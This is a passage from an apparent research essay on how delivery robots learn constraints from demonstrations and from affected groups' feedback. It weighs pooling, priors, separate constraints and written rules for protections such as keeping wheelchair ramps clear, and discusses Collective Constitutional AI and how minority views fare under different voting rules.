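Individual incidents also can't show whether robots obstruct wheelchair users more often than other people. Suppose robots obstruct wheelchair users in 3 percent of encounters and everyone else in 1 percent. In 100 encounters with wheelchair users, a city would expect about three obstructions, but it would see three or more about 8 percent of the time even if the rate were only 1 percent. In 500 encounters it would expect 15, and a 1 percent rate would produce that many or more only about once in 5,000 times. Los Angeles,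 Santa Monica and West Hollywood already set data-reporting standards for delivery robots, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. To make this comparison, they would need companies to count encounters with and without obstructions and record which ones involved mobility aids.

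## Ways to add affected groups' feedback to the inference

A wheelchair user who finds a delivery robot on a ramp can photograph it, wave it away, say which other spot would have been better, complain to the company, or demand a rule that robots never stop on ramps. Each of these responses provides evidence missing from couriers' recordings, and none requires the user to drive the robot. Liu and colleagues give a similar reason for the growing interest in learning from interventions: only people who can operate the system can give demonstrations.

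### What people can signal

| Signal | What it adds to demonstrations | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Example of unacceptable conduct | Something is wrong even though demonstrators do it, or never had a reason to | Which part of the example was wrong |
| Intervention | When the robot should have acted differently, and often in what direction | Whether people who did nothing approved |
| Comparison | Which of two actions is worse | Where the unacceptable begins |
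| Complaint or other sanction | Somebody objected to what happened | Often, which rule the robot broke |
| Stated rule | What the prohibition covers, including situations that have never occurred | Exact limits, such as how close is too close |

Interventions can be hard to interpret. In the experiments for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, but only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of their corrections had a higher expected future reward than the robot's own action. These supervisors intervened to help the robot complete the task, whereas a pedestrian may intervene because the robot is making good progress at the pedestrian's expense.

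Inaction is even harder to interpret. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes a common assumption in this research that a person who doesn't intervene endorses what the robot is doing. Suppose a robot waits on ramps 1,000 times, a wheelchair user turns up during 20 of those waits, and five of the 20 object. A learner that counts silence as approval would record 99.5 percent approval, even though a quarter of the people who needed the ramp objected. The other 15 may have found another way in.

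### Constraints from comparisons and corrections

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use two kinds of judgment. People compare two trajectories and pick the safer one, and they also label each trajectory safe or unsafe. A neural network gives every step a cost, and C(τ) is the discounted total for a trajectory τ. Training fits the network to these two formulas:

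probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂)))

probability of the label "safe" = 1 / (1 + e^C(τ))

The comparisons rank the trajectories. The labels fix the boundary, which lies where the total cost is zero.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices between pairs into scores. It can rank trajectories correctly and still underestimate the costs of the worst ones. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon after, so a few trajectories have very high costs, and these raise the average that a soft constraint limits. If the learned costs are too low, the robot can satisfy the learned limit while exceeding the real one. The researchers therefore train the network to give unsafe trajectories costs above a margin δ, instead of just above zero.

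This method kept the average cost below the true limit in all six simulated robot tasks, while a version with the standard model exceeded the limit in five. In one navigation task with a limit of 20, the cost was 18.5 with this method and 27.0 with the standard model, for almost the same reward.

The method assumes that feedback contains no noise or inconsistency, so it does not account for disagreement among raters. Under the label formula alone, the network would classify a trajectory as unsafe if more than half of its labels were "unsafe". With the margin of 1 that worked best in the experiments, this threshold falls to about 41 percent. If one rater in ten uses a wheelchair and only those raters object to a robot on a ramp, the learner will classify the ramp as safe at either threshold.

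*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns constraints from interventions in which a person watching the robot supplies only a direction, such as left or right. The constraint is a weighted sum of features, and learning starts with a box containing every combination of weights considered possible. The method assumes that corrections on average point toward a better and safer course, and that people make them while the robot is still within what they consider safe. After each correction, it discards the weights that contradict these assumptions. The robot then acts on weights near the middle of the remaining region, so that each correction, whatever its direction, removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of unknown weights.

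In a simulation with two unknown weights and computer-generated corrections, the method needed about 12 corrections on average. A method adapted from earlier work needed about 240, even though it also used the strength of each correction.

Discarded weights never come back, so a mistaken correction is permanent and nobody can outvote the person who made it. The assumption about timing also suits a supervisor at a keyboard better than a wheelchair user who finds the robot already parked on the ramp. If that person pushed the robot aside and the learner treated the push as an ordinary correction, it would infer that the robot had still been safe there and discard the weights that prohibit stopping on the ramp. Xie and colleagues provide an emergency stop for robots that have gone too far, but the algorithm learns nothing from its use.

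### Learning from sanctions

A complaint, a glare or a refusal to cooperate shows that somebody disapproves, but often doesn't show what they disapprove of. People other than the target of such a sanction can also learn from it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats this as a basic difference between a sanction and a penalty in reinforcement learning, which affects only the agent that receives it. In principle, a robot could learn to keep off ramps by watching a wheelchair user scold another robot.

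In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn rules from this kind of evidence. Two AI agents discussed difficult exam questions with a third agent, a newcomer. The two followed a hidden rule about the form of their messages, for example that each must contain a certain symbol. If the newcomer broke the rule, they refused to share reasoning that would have helped it answer. The study used 48 such rules, all arbitrary so that the newcomer could not know them from its training.

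Access to a record of the last ten discussions was not enough for a newcomer to follow the community's rule, even when it ran on a leading model. The researchers then added a component that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the rule. The most successful version imitated the other agents' messages without working out a rule, and complied about 61 percent of the time. Compliance depended heavily on the model inside the component, averaging 69 percent for the best of three and about 35 percent for the other two. It was only 17 percent for rules that required an exact count, such as using a word exactly twice.

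The agents in the community could also have personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the real rule. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the component's description of it added a second symbol and two extra words. Components that looked at which messages had been refused copied fewer habits but still copied some. Wynn and colleagues then tested habits that would hurt a newcomer who copied them, for instance by having an agent open with a sonnet while the newcomer had a limit of 200 words. Both accuracy and compliance dropped steeply. A robot with this weakness might learn from complaints to keep off ramps, but also to wait only beside red doors, because the robots that nobody scolded happened to be there.

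*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the sanctions easier to read and used stronger models. Each model played a newcomer running errands in simulated places such as a café or a clothing store, where a red X appeared on anyone who broke a hidden rule. In new test episodes after 200 steps of this, Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation 55.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 percent. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7 percent.

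The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had a theory that forbade 173 moves it saw others make without sanction, and it dropped the theory only when it was penalized itself. It was better than Wynn and colleagues' newcomers at ignoring irrelevant habits, never mistaking one for the rule, but it was tested on this only with eight rules it had already mastered.

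A robot that learns a prohibition from complaints has to block somebody's path before it learns not to, which harms the people it blocks. Stating the rule in advance avoids most of this harm. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents receive the norms in words at the start and can report one another. A reported agent may be removed and lose all later reward. The reports enforce a rule the agents already know, so nobody has to infer the rule from complaints.

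### Four points of entry

Suppose wheelchair users have complained about robots on ramps. The engineer could add the complaints to the courier recordings, use them to set a prior over constraints, learn a separate constraint from them, or add a rule directly.

The first option turns the protection into a vote. At a 5 percent slip rate, each ramp stop in the courier record counts for ln 13.3, or 2.590 units of log-likelihood, in favor of leaving the ramp open. Each bay stop counts for ln 2.85, or 1.047 units, in favor of protecting it. With 60 ramp stops and 40 bay stops, the record favors "no ramp rule" by

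60 × 2.590 − 40 × 1.047 = 113.5 units

If each complaint counts as much as one bay stop, it takes 109 complaints to outweigh 100 demonstrations. If the company records 1,000 stops in the same proportions, it takes 1,084 complaints. The number of complaints needed therefore depends on how much courier data the company decided to collect, not on how badly anyone needs the ramp.

Giving each complaint more weight reduces the number needed, but the result still depends on whether there are enough complaints to outweigh the demonstrations. If a complaint is 19 times as likely when the protection should hold as when it shouldn't, it counts for 2.94 units and 39 complaints are enough. If it is one and a half times as likely, it counts for 0.41 units and 280 are needed.

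Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove a related result for comparisons. Suppose a single reward model learns from unlimited comparisons by people of several types. It will rank all trajectories exactly as one type does if that type's share of the data exceeds

(T − 1) / (N + T)

T is the number of trajectories, and N is the smallest number of trajectories that the dominant type ranks between any two that the types rank differently. The couriers have three choices and disagree only about the order of ramp and bay. The careless couriers rank nothing between those two, so N is zero and the threshold is two-thirds. At 90 percent of the couriers, the careless ones exceed that threshold and would dictate the ranking.

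The four options compare as follows if 60 percent of the recorded stops are on the ramp:

| Where the feedback enters | Needed against 100 courier stops | Needed against 1,000 courier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Same pool as the demonstrations | 109 complaints | 1,084 complaints |
| Prior over constraints | Prior odds of about 10^49 to 1 | Prior odds of about 10^493 to 1 |
| Separate constraint for the group | 5 complaints | 5 complaints |
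| Rule added directly | The rule | The rule |

Enough data will override a prior. If an engineer listened to wheelchair users and gave the ramp rule a prior probability of 99 percent, that would add 4.6 units, which two ramp stops would cancel. Priors are more useful where recordings are scarce. If only two couriers ever visited a building with a ramp and both kept off it, a prior of 10 percent would rise to 47 percent, and a prior of 90 percent would rise to almost 99.

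The third option learns a separate constraint from the complaints, without using the couriers' recordings. Unlike the constraints MMICRL learns after sorting demonstrators into types, this constraint would describe what wheelchair users want robots to avoid. Under the same assumptions, five complaints raise a suspicion from 10 percent to 95 percent, and no amount of courier data can lower it.

Lin and Brown offer some evidence that separating types of users helps. They simulated users who had different goals but avoided the same dangers, with one type supplying ten times as much data as the others. Their method learns a separate behavior for each type it detects and lets the robot combine these behaviors in new tasks. The imbalance worsened the method's reward and safety cost by less than 0.02 on a normalized scale, compared with at least 0.1 for a pooled reward model. But the robot was safe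 because every type shared the same safety criteria. If one type were careless couriers, the robot could choose to wait on the ramp as they do.

A rule added directly needs no complaints to support it. Its weakness is the opposite of a prior's, because no amount of data will remove the rule if it is wrong. An engineer can combine the last two options by writing a rule that robots must keep ramps clear and learning from wheelchair users' feedback how much space that requires.

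### Combining several groups' prohibitions

Once each group has its own prohibitions, the engineer needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is to prohibit an action if any group objects to it. No group can then lose a protection because others don't share it, whereas Oesterling and colleagues warn that majority votes can silence minority views.

The cost is that every group's mistakes count too. Suppose there are ten groups, and for a given harmless action each has an independent 5 percent chance of a false prohibition. The robot will wrongly treat the action as forbidden with probability

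1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

A robot with three acceptable places to wait would wrongly rule out all three about 6 percent of the time. To lower the combined error rate for one action to 5 percent, each group's error rate would have to be about 0.5 percent.

A quorum of at least two objecting groups out of ten lowers the rate of these errors to 8.6 percent, and a quorum of three lowers it to 1.2 percent. But if only wheelchair users ask for clear ramps, neither quorum protects the ramp. Like pooling, a quorum decides by vote, but among groups instead of couriers. The gain in accuracy depends on the groups making independent mistakes. If they all make the same mistake because they judged the same misleading picture, the error rate is 5 percent whether the quorum is one, two or three.

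The engineer could instead protect the worst-off group, by choosing the option whose largest loss to any group is smallest. In this invented example, the numbers are minutes that a robot costs each person it affects:

| Where the robot waits | Wheelchair users | Blind pedestrians | People expecting parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ramp | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the wall | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Across the street | 0 | 0 | 3 |

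If each group objects to any waiting spot that delays it, and one objection is enough to prohibit a spot, the robot has nowhere to wait. If two groups must object, the only prohibited spot is by the wall, which blind pedestrians may be following with a cane. The robot can still wait at the ramp, although this causes the largest loss of time in the table. Minimizing the worst-off group's loss sends the robot across the street, where nobody loses more than three minutes.

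That rule requires measuring everyone's losses on the same scale, and minutes are a poor measure of what someone loses when they can't enter a building. The rule also rewards people for exaggerating. If the people expecting parcels claimed to lose five minutes instead of three, the robot would move to the wall.

The conflict is worse when one group's prohibition blocks something that another group needs to do. At the corner without a curb ramp described earlier, a wheelchair user has to roll along the edge of the road to the next driveway. If there were a bicycle lane there and cyclists wanted slow vehicles kept out of it, a self-driving wheelchair that obeyed every group's objections would leave its user stranded, while a delivery robot could turn back and only delay a parcel.

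In this case the engineer may not need to choose between the groups. The cyclists might be content with a rule that keeps delivery robots out of the lane and lets wheelchairs in. But a constraint learned over positions and speeds alone can't make that exception, so the type of vehicle has to be one of the features.

### Choosing what to ask

Complaints come only after something has gone wrong, and only from people who make the effort to report it. Targeted questioning means asking affected people about situations where the learner is unsure or has little data. If ramps appear in one recording in a hundred, 20 recordings picked at random have an 82 percent chance of including none, so showing wheelchair users 20 pictures of robots near ramps would be a much better use of their time.

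*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes how to choose such situations, although its method collects demonstrations instead of opinions. The algorithm samples several constraints that fit the data so far and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each one. It then picks a start and a goal so that the best permitted route between them is likely to touch the real boundary near that point, and requests a demonstration of that trip. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadcopter, and on a real robot arm, this produced more accurate constraints than requesting random trips. An engineer could use the same uncertain points to decide which scenes to show to affected people.

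The choice of learner matters because a learner can be confident and wrong. After the 100 courier stops, a pooled learner that started with no preference would put the odds against the ramp rule at about 10^49 to 1. An engineer who asked only about the points where that learner was most uncertain would never ask about ramps. The test that Subramanian and colleagues use to decide whether to collect more recordings also misses this problem, because it depends on the robot's reward, and a robot that confidently waits on ramps gets a high reward. The engineer should therefore look for uncertainty in the constraint learned from the affected group's feedback, which stays uncertain until someone asks that group.

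Even well-chosen questions fail if the data omit the relevant feature. For example, the couriers' recordings might show only whether they waited at the door or in the bay, although half the doors have ramps. Wheelchair users who see pictures of the buildings will say that a robot must not wait at the doors with ramps but may wait at the others. Because the learner can't distinguish the two kinds of door, it concludes that opinion about waiting at doors is evenly split, and more questions make it more confident in that conclusion.

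*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites an earlier warning that corrections can mislead a robot if they concern something outside the explanations it considers. Xie and colleagues' algorithm can detect some such failures, because its estimate drifts to the edge of the box of possible weights when no combination inside fits the corrections. In a simulation where the true weights lay outside the box, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections. The problem in that test was a box that was too small, which is easier to fix than a missing feature. Even if the algorithm had detected a missing feature, it would not have identified ramps as that feature.

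If the engineer asks an open-ended question, such as what would make a waiting place unacceptable, a wheelchair user could answer that it depends on whether there is a ramp. The engineer then has to mark the ramps in the old recordings and give the robot a way to recognize new ones.

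## Who speaks for a group, and which protections should be written down

An engineer who wants to ask wheelchair users about ramps has to decide which users to ask and what to do when they disagree. The engineer also has to decide whether to add their answers to the data, where later recordings may outweigh them, or to write them down as a rule that stays in force until someone with the authority to change it does.

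### Finding the people a protection serves

People count as affected because of what the robot does to them, whether or not they belong to an organized group. A robot on a ramp obstructs wheelchair users, but also people with walkers and parents with strollers. Some of them may have stopped coming to the building because the ramp was so often blocked. An engineer who recruits at the entrance or from complaint files will miss them.

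A random sample of the public will include few people from a small minority. If one person in 200 uses a wheelchair, a sample of 1,000 people will include about five wheelchair users. Disability organizations can find more, but their members may have stronger views, or more practice at getting around, than people who never joined. Recruiting through clinics and transport services as well makes it less likely that the same people are missing every time. Pay also affects who can take part, because a fee that covers an hour's conversation may not cover an accessible taxi or a personal assistant's time.

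When people are consulted matters as much as who is recruited. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed studies of robots and autistic people. Most of the studies had not involved autistic people in design, and nearly a fifth had not included their perspectives at any stage. Most aimed to provide treatment. Only 13.9 percent used robots that did not look human, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer such robots. Autistic people asked only to rate a robot's behavior would have had no say in its purpose. In inverse constraint learning, the nominal reward represents that purpose, and a wrong reward can produce false prohibitions. Affected people therefore need to see the reward as well as the list of prohibitions.

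### When members of a group disagree

Some disagreement among annotators comes from how the question is asked. Rizvi also built AUTALIC, a collection of Reddit sentences that nine annotators labeled as ableist toward autistic people or not. In a related study, annotators tried different labeling schemes over several rounds. In the fourth round, they rated sentences on a scale, answered questions from which a program calculated a score, and compared sentences with one another. They then met, repeated these tasks together, and simplified the labeling scheme, which changed how the researchers asked the question.

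AUTALIC's annotators also saw the text around each sentence, which can be needed to classify it. One sentence was hard to classify alone, but the sentences around it showed that it referred to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. A photograph of a robot on a ramp could mislead in the same way if it did not show whether the robot was waiting there or crossing.

Other disagreement reflects different needs. Suppose nine in ten wheelchair users can turn in 1.5 meters, and the tenth has a larger powered chair that needs 2 meters. A majority vote would settle on 1.5 meters and shut out people with larger chairs, just as the couriers' majority shut out wheelchair users. For questions about space, the engineer should use the largest need that somebody can demonstrate. Finding that need takes a bigger panel than a vote would. A random panel of ten has a 35 percent chance of including nobody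 with the larger chair, and it takes 29 people to bring that chance below 5 percent.

### The burden of being asked

Members of small groups get asked to take part more often. Suppose 200 wheelchair users in a city are willing to take part, and ten robot companies each hold four panels of 20 people a year. That makes 800 places, or four sessions a year for each person. If the companies filled the same 800 places from 200,000 other residents, each resident would take part about once every 250 years.

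Companies could share a panel and publish its answers with the reasons, so that people don't have to explain to each company why ramps matter. They could also promise to respond to the panel, though that wouldn't oblige them to do what it asks. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about making AI safe in June 2023, and OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

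### Checking an objection

If one group's objection is enough to prohibit an action, mistaken objections will also become prohibitions, so somebody has to review them. Comparing average losses is a poor way to do this. In the earlier examples, a robot on the ramp delayed a wheelchair user by ten minutes, but this happened in only one of every 50 waits, so the average loss was 0.2 minutes per wait. Sending the robot across the street delays the person expecting the parcel by three minutes every time. A reviewer who compared these averages would dismiss the wheelchair user's objection even though it was true.

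A reviewer can instead ask whether the robot does what the objector describes, whether this causes the harm claimed, and whether a narrower rule would prevent that harm. If someone objects that robots in the marked bay block the ramp, a visit to the building can settle the matter, regardless of how many other people complained. If the bay is well clear of the ramp, the reviewer can reject the objection and record why.

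The company can keep its robots away from the disputed spot until the review is finished, with a deadline so that a restriction based on an unfounded objection doesn't become permanent through neglect. Neither the company nor the objectors should decide alone, because every restriction burdens the company, and other people may need the place the objectors want closed.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

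A large experiment in public input produced written rules instead of labels. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from 1,002 American adults for use in Constitutional AI. In this method, one language model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its judgments are used to train another model. The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant.

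Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, writes that the final principles were those that a majority of voters on each statement supported, and that the process left minority views aside. The project's own account of the selection is different. A program first sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement then received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

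The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. To pass, a statement needed agreement from about 85 percent of each group if both agreed equally, or from at least 72.3 percent of one group if everyone in the other agreed. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the project, likewise describes a threshold of consensus within both groups.

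The effect is easiest to see with invented votes, in which the larger group makes up 80 percent of the participants:

| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All voters who agree | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.45 | No |
| 60% | 100% | 68% | 0.60 | No |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
| 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.96 | Yes |

The top row contradicts Caputo's description, because a statement with 82 percent support fails when half of the smaller group does not agree with it. Caputo mentions that the real groups disagreed about whether AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and that statement is not among the 75 final principles. Two opposing statements, one favoring the common good and the other individual liberty, also lacked consensus across the groups and are not among the principles.

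Caputo is still right that minority views could be left out. In the second row, everyone in the smaller group and most of the larger group support a protection. It fails under the consensus rule, although it would have passed a simple majority vote. The rule stops a majority from imposing a principle on a minority, but it also makes it harder for a minority to get a principle adopted.

The groups were also based on opinion, so people who share a need may be split between them if they vote differently on other things. In the bottom row, 2 percent of each group is disabled, all of them reject a statement, and everyone else accepts it. The statement would still score 0.96, as high as any statement in the project received. The team balanced its sample by age, gender, income and geography, but had no data on race because it relied on a survey company's categories. It also chose not to analyze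 votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. That choice is understandable, but without the analysis there is no way to check whether the people a principle concerns agreed with it.

The screening may have excluded others. According to the post, participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilot participants without this background had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but that is a much weaker condition than the filter required. A similar filter for a delivery robot would exclude people who know a good deal about blocked ramps but nothing about AI.

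The process did produce a principle favoring answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution lacked. Voters give up nothing by supporting such a principle, so many of the ninety careless couriers might also vote to keep ramps clear. Asking people what the rule should be can therefore recover a protection that their behavior doesn't reflect.

Two models trained in the same way, one on each constitution, performed about equally well on language and mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, especially disability. Anthropic called the overall difference in bias clear but small, and the researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its principles. Caputo cites an October 2023 New York Times report that Claude still used the constitution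 Anthropic had written rather than the public one.

### Why common conduct can be a poor guide

Public votes and recorded conduct are both weak evidence of what people are entitled to. Arnold and colleagues use shoplifting as an example, since how often people steal does not show whether theft is permissible. They also point out that different actions can fulfill the same norm. One person may help a patient in pain by calling a nurse, and another by holding the patient's hand. A program that compares only the actions would treat them as contradictory.

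They conclude that a machine needs explicit norms, which people can inspect and correct, alongside whatever it learns. This part of their argument against inverse reinforcement learning applies fully to a neural network that scores actions, but less to Scobee and Sastry's method, which outputs a list of prohibitions that an engineer can read and edit. The other part of their objection still applies to an editable list, because the engineer needs some reason besides the record to add the ramp.

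Legal theory offers such a reason. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) quotes the Court's explanation that a bill of rights withdraws certain subjects from politics "to place them beyond the reach of majorities". If keeping a ramp clear is part of a right of access, then the sixty couriers who stopped on it violated that right, and their number is not evidence against it.

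Caputo draws a fuller account from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A judge with a hard case first looks for principles that fit past decisions. A principle has to fit most of the important decisions, but the judge can treat some as mistakes. The judge then chooses the fitting principle that shows the legal record in its best moral light. In making this choice, the judge normally gives weight to what the community believes, but gives the majority's opinion much less weight, or none, where serious rights are at stake.

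Inverse constraint learning has an equivalent of only the first step. It looks for constraints that fit the demonstrations, sometimes allowing for demonstrators' mistakes, but the calculation includes no judgment about whether a common practice is wrong.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a two-stage rule that could supply this judgment from outside. The first stage excludes any option that violates a minimum set of rights, however well it scores on everything else. If there is too little information to tell whether an option violates these rights, the evaluator must not mark the requirement as satisfied. The second stage compares the remaining options on performance, accessibility and other criteria. Ahn adds that strong majority support is not enough to justify removing a protection.

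Of the three waiting places compared earlier, the first stage would rule out the ramp before anyone counted minutes. It would rule out the spot against the wall only if someone had listed blind pedestrians' path as a right. Otherwise that spot would go to the second stage, where the many people expecting parcels could outweigh a few blind pedestrians. The result therefore depends heavily on who writes the list of rights.

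### What written rules get wrong

Majorities and developers also write rules. Anthropic's employees chose the principles in the company's original constitution. Pennsylvania's law treating delivery robots as pedestrians favors the robots' operators over people who need the sidewalk. A city council may have overlooked wheelchair users, or considered them and given robots priority.

Written rules also leave some cases unclear. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that general words have a clear core of meaning and an uncertain edge. "Robots must not block ramps" clearly covers a robot parked in the middle of a ramp. It is less clear whether the rule covers a robot that is crossing the ramp or waiting half a meter from the bottom, or whether a temporary board over a step counts as a ramp.

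If a language model has to interpret the rule, its training data can reintroduce majority views. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the principle that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful answers well, but the researchers acknowledged that it had to work out for itself what the principle meant, presumably drawing on its training data. Abiri and Towfigh go further and argue that later adjustments change a model's output but leave the majority's outlook as its default. They make a legal argument and do not test it. A route planner that treats a ramp as forbidden will stay off it regardless of what the planner learned from couriers, but the robot's ramp detector may still have been trained mainly on places without ramps.

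How people behave can fill in much of what a rule leaves out. Recordings of careful couriers show how close to a ramp they stop, how long they pause while crossing it, and what they do when the bay is full. Behavior is also good evidence for conventions, such as which side of a path to keep to. If nearly everyone keeps right, a robot should too, because the purpose is to do what others expect. The objection about rights has little force for conventions of this kind.

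But examples also need rules. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat when entering a church to show his son how to behave. The son cannot tell from the act alone which features to copy. Caputo therefore suggests combining written principles with decided cases, with members of the public judging how a principle applies to particular situations. For ramps, wheelchair users could judge pictures of robots at various distances, and the learner would know from the written rule what those judgments are about.

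### A written minimum with learned additions

A mixed design would keep two lists. W contains written prohibitions, and L contains those the robot learns from demonstrations and feedback. The robot may do only what neither list forbids:

permitted actions = all actions − (W ∪ L)

New recordings can change L but not W. With the original 100 courier stops, L contains the fire exit. If someone has written the ramp into W, the robot can stop only in the bay, and the ramp stays prohibited however many new recordings show couriers stopping there.

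Simply placing the two lists side by side can shift the harm to someone else. Suppose a fourth place to wait is a strip of raised paving that blind pedestrians follow. It is inconvenient, with a weight of 0.5, and every courier avoids it. Once the exit is forbidden, the remaining weights are 4 for the ramp, 2 for the bay and 0.5 for the strip. Forbidding the strip would gain ln(6.5/6), or 0.08, which is below the usual threshold of 0.1, so the learner leaves the strip open. Under the maximum entropy model, a robot would wait on the strip about 8 percent of the time if it could use the ramp, and 20 percent of the time after the written rule closes the ramp.

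The engineer can prevent this by running the inference again with the written rule in force. The engineer has to set aside the sixty ramp stops, because they violate that rule and would make the whole record impossible under the model. For the forty stops in the bay, the gain from forbidding the strip is ln(2.5/2), or 0.22, and the learner adds the strip to L. In longer recordings, the engineer should remove only the step that broke the written rule. A courier who stopped on a ramp may also have been the only one to cross a courtyard, and deleting the whole recording could lead the learner to forbid the courtyard.

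Writing a rule makes most sense if the harm is serious, people already know about it, and most demonstrators have little reason to avoid it. The robot must also be able to detect what the rule refers to.

| Protection | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not wait on a ramp or curb cut | Write | Serious and easy to state, but many couriers ignore it |
| Leave the sidewalk when someone says to | Write, with a safe way to do it | Recordings of people on foot seldom contain the order |
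| Do not exceed a street's limit on robots | Write | A single robot's route cannot reveal it |
| Leave room to turn beside a ramp | Write a minimum and learn the rest from wheelchair users | The distance varies with the place and the wheelchair |
| Keep to the usual side of a path | Learn | Common conduct is what makes it the rule |

Affected people must be able to contest both lists. If L wrongly bars a self-driving wheelchair from the road at a corner without a curb ramp, its user can show the reviewer the corner, and the engineer can remove the prohibition. If somebody wrote "stay out of the road" into W, the user is stranded until a person changes the rule, so W needs a quick way to add exceptions, such as one for wheelchairs. Ahn proposes dividing the authority to change the rules and having outsiders audit its use. A company that could edit the list alone might remove the wheelchair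 exception once it became expensive.

Written prohibitions can also conflict. Suppose one rule forbids a robot to block a curb cut and another forbids it to move when someone is close. If someone comes close while the robot is on a curb cut, it has no permitted action. Ahn recognizes that an emergency stop can be dangerous and wants designers to define a safe state for each kind of machine. The collision in West Hollywood, where a robot's fail-safe stop put it in the path of a man on a scooter, is a reason to define one for sidewalk robots. Designers might let a robot creep off a curb cut before it stops, but they would have to decide with wheelchair users how close it may come to people while doing so. Ahn reports no implementation or data, so the case for the mixed design rests on argument and small calculations like those for the couriers.

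Finally, the rule works only where the robot recognizes a ramp. If it misses one ramp in ten and chooses between that ramp and the bay as a careless courier would, it will still block about one ramp in fifteen. Recordings of couriers who behave the same way won't expose the error, but a wheelchair user's report of the blocked ramp can, provided the company uses the report to correct its map instead of counting it as one vote against sixty.
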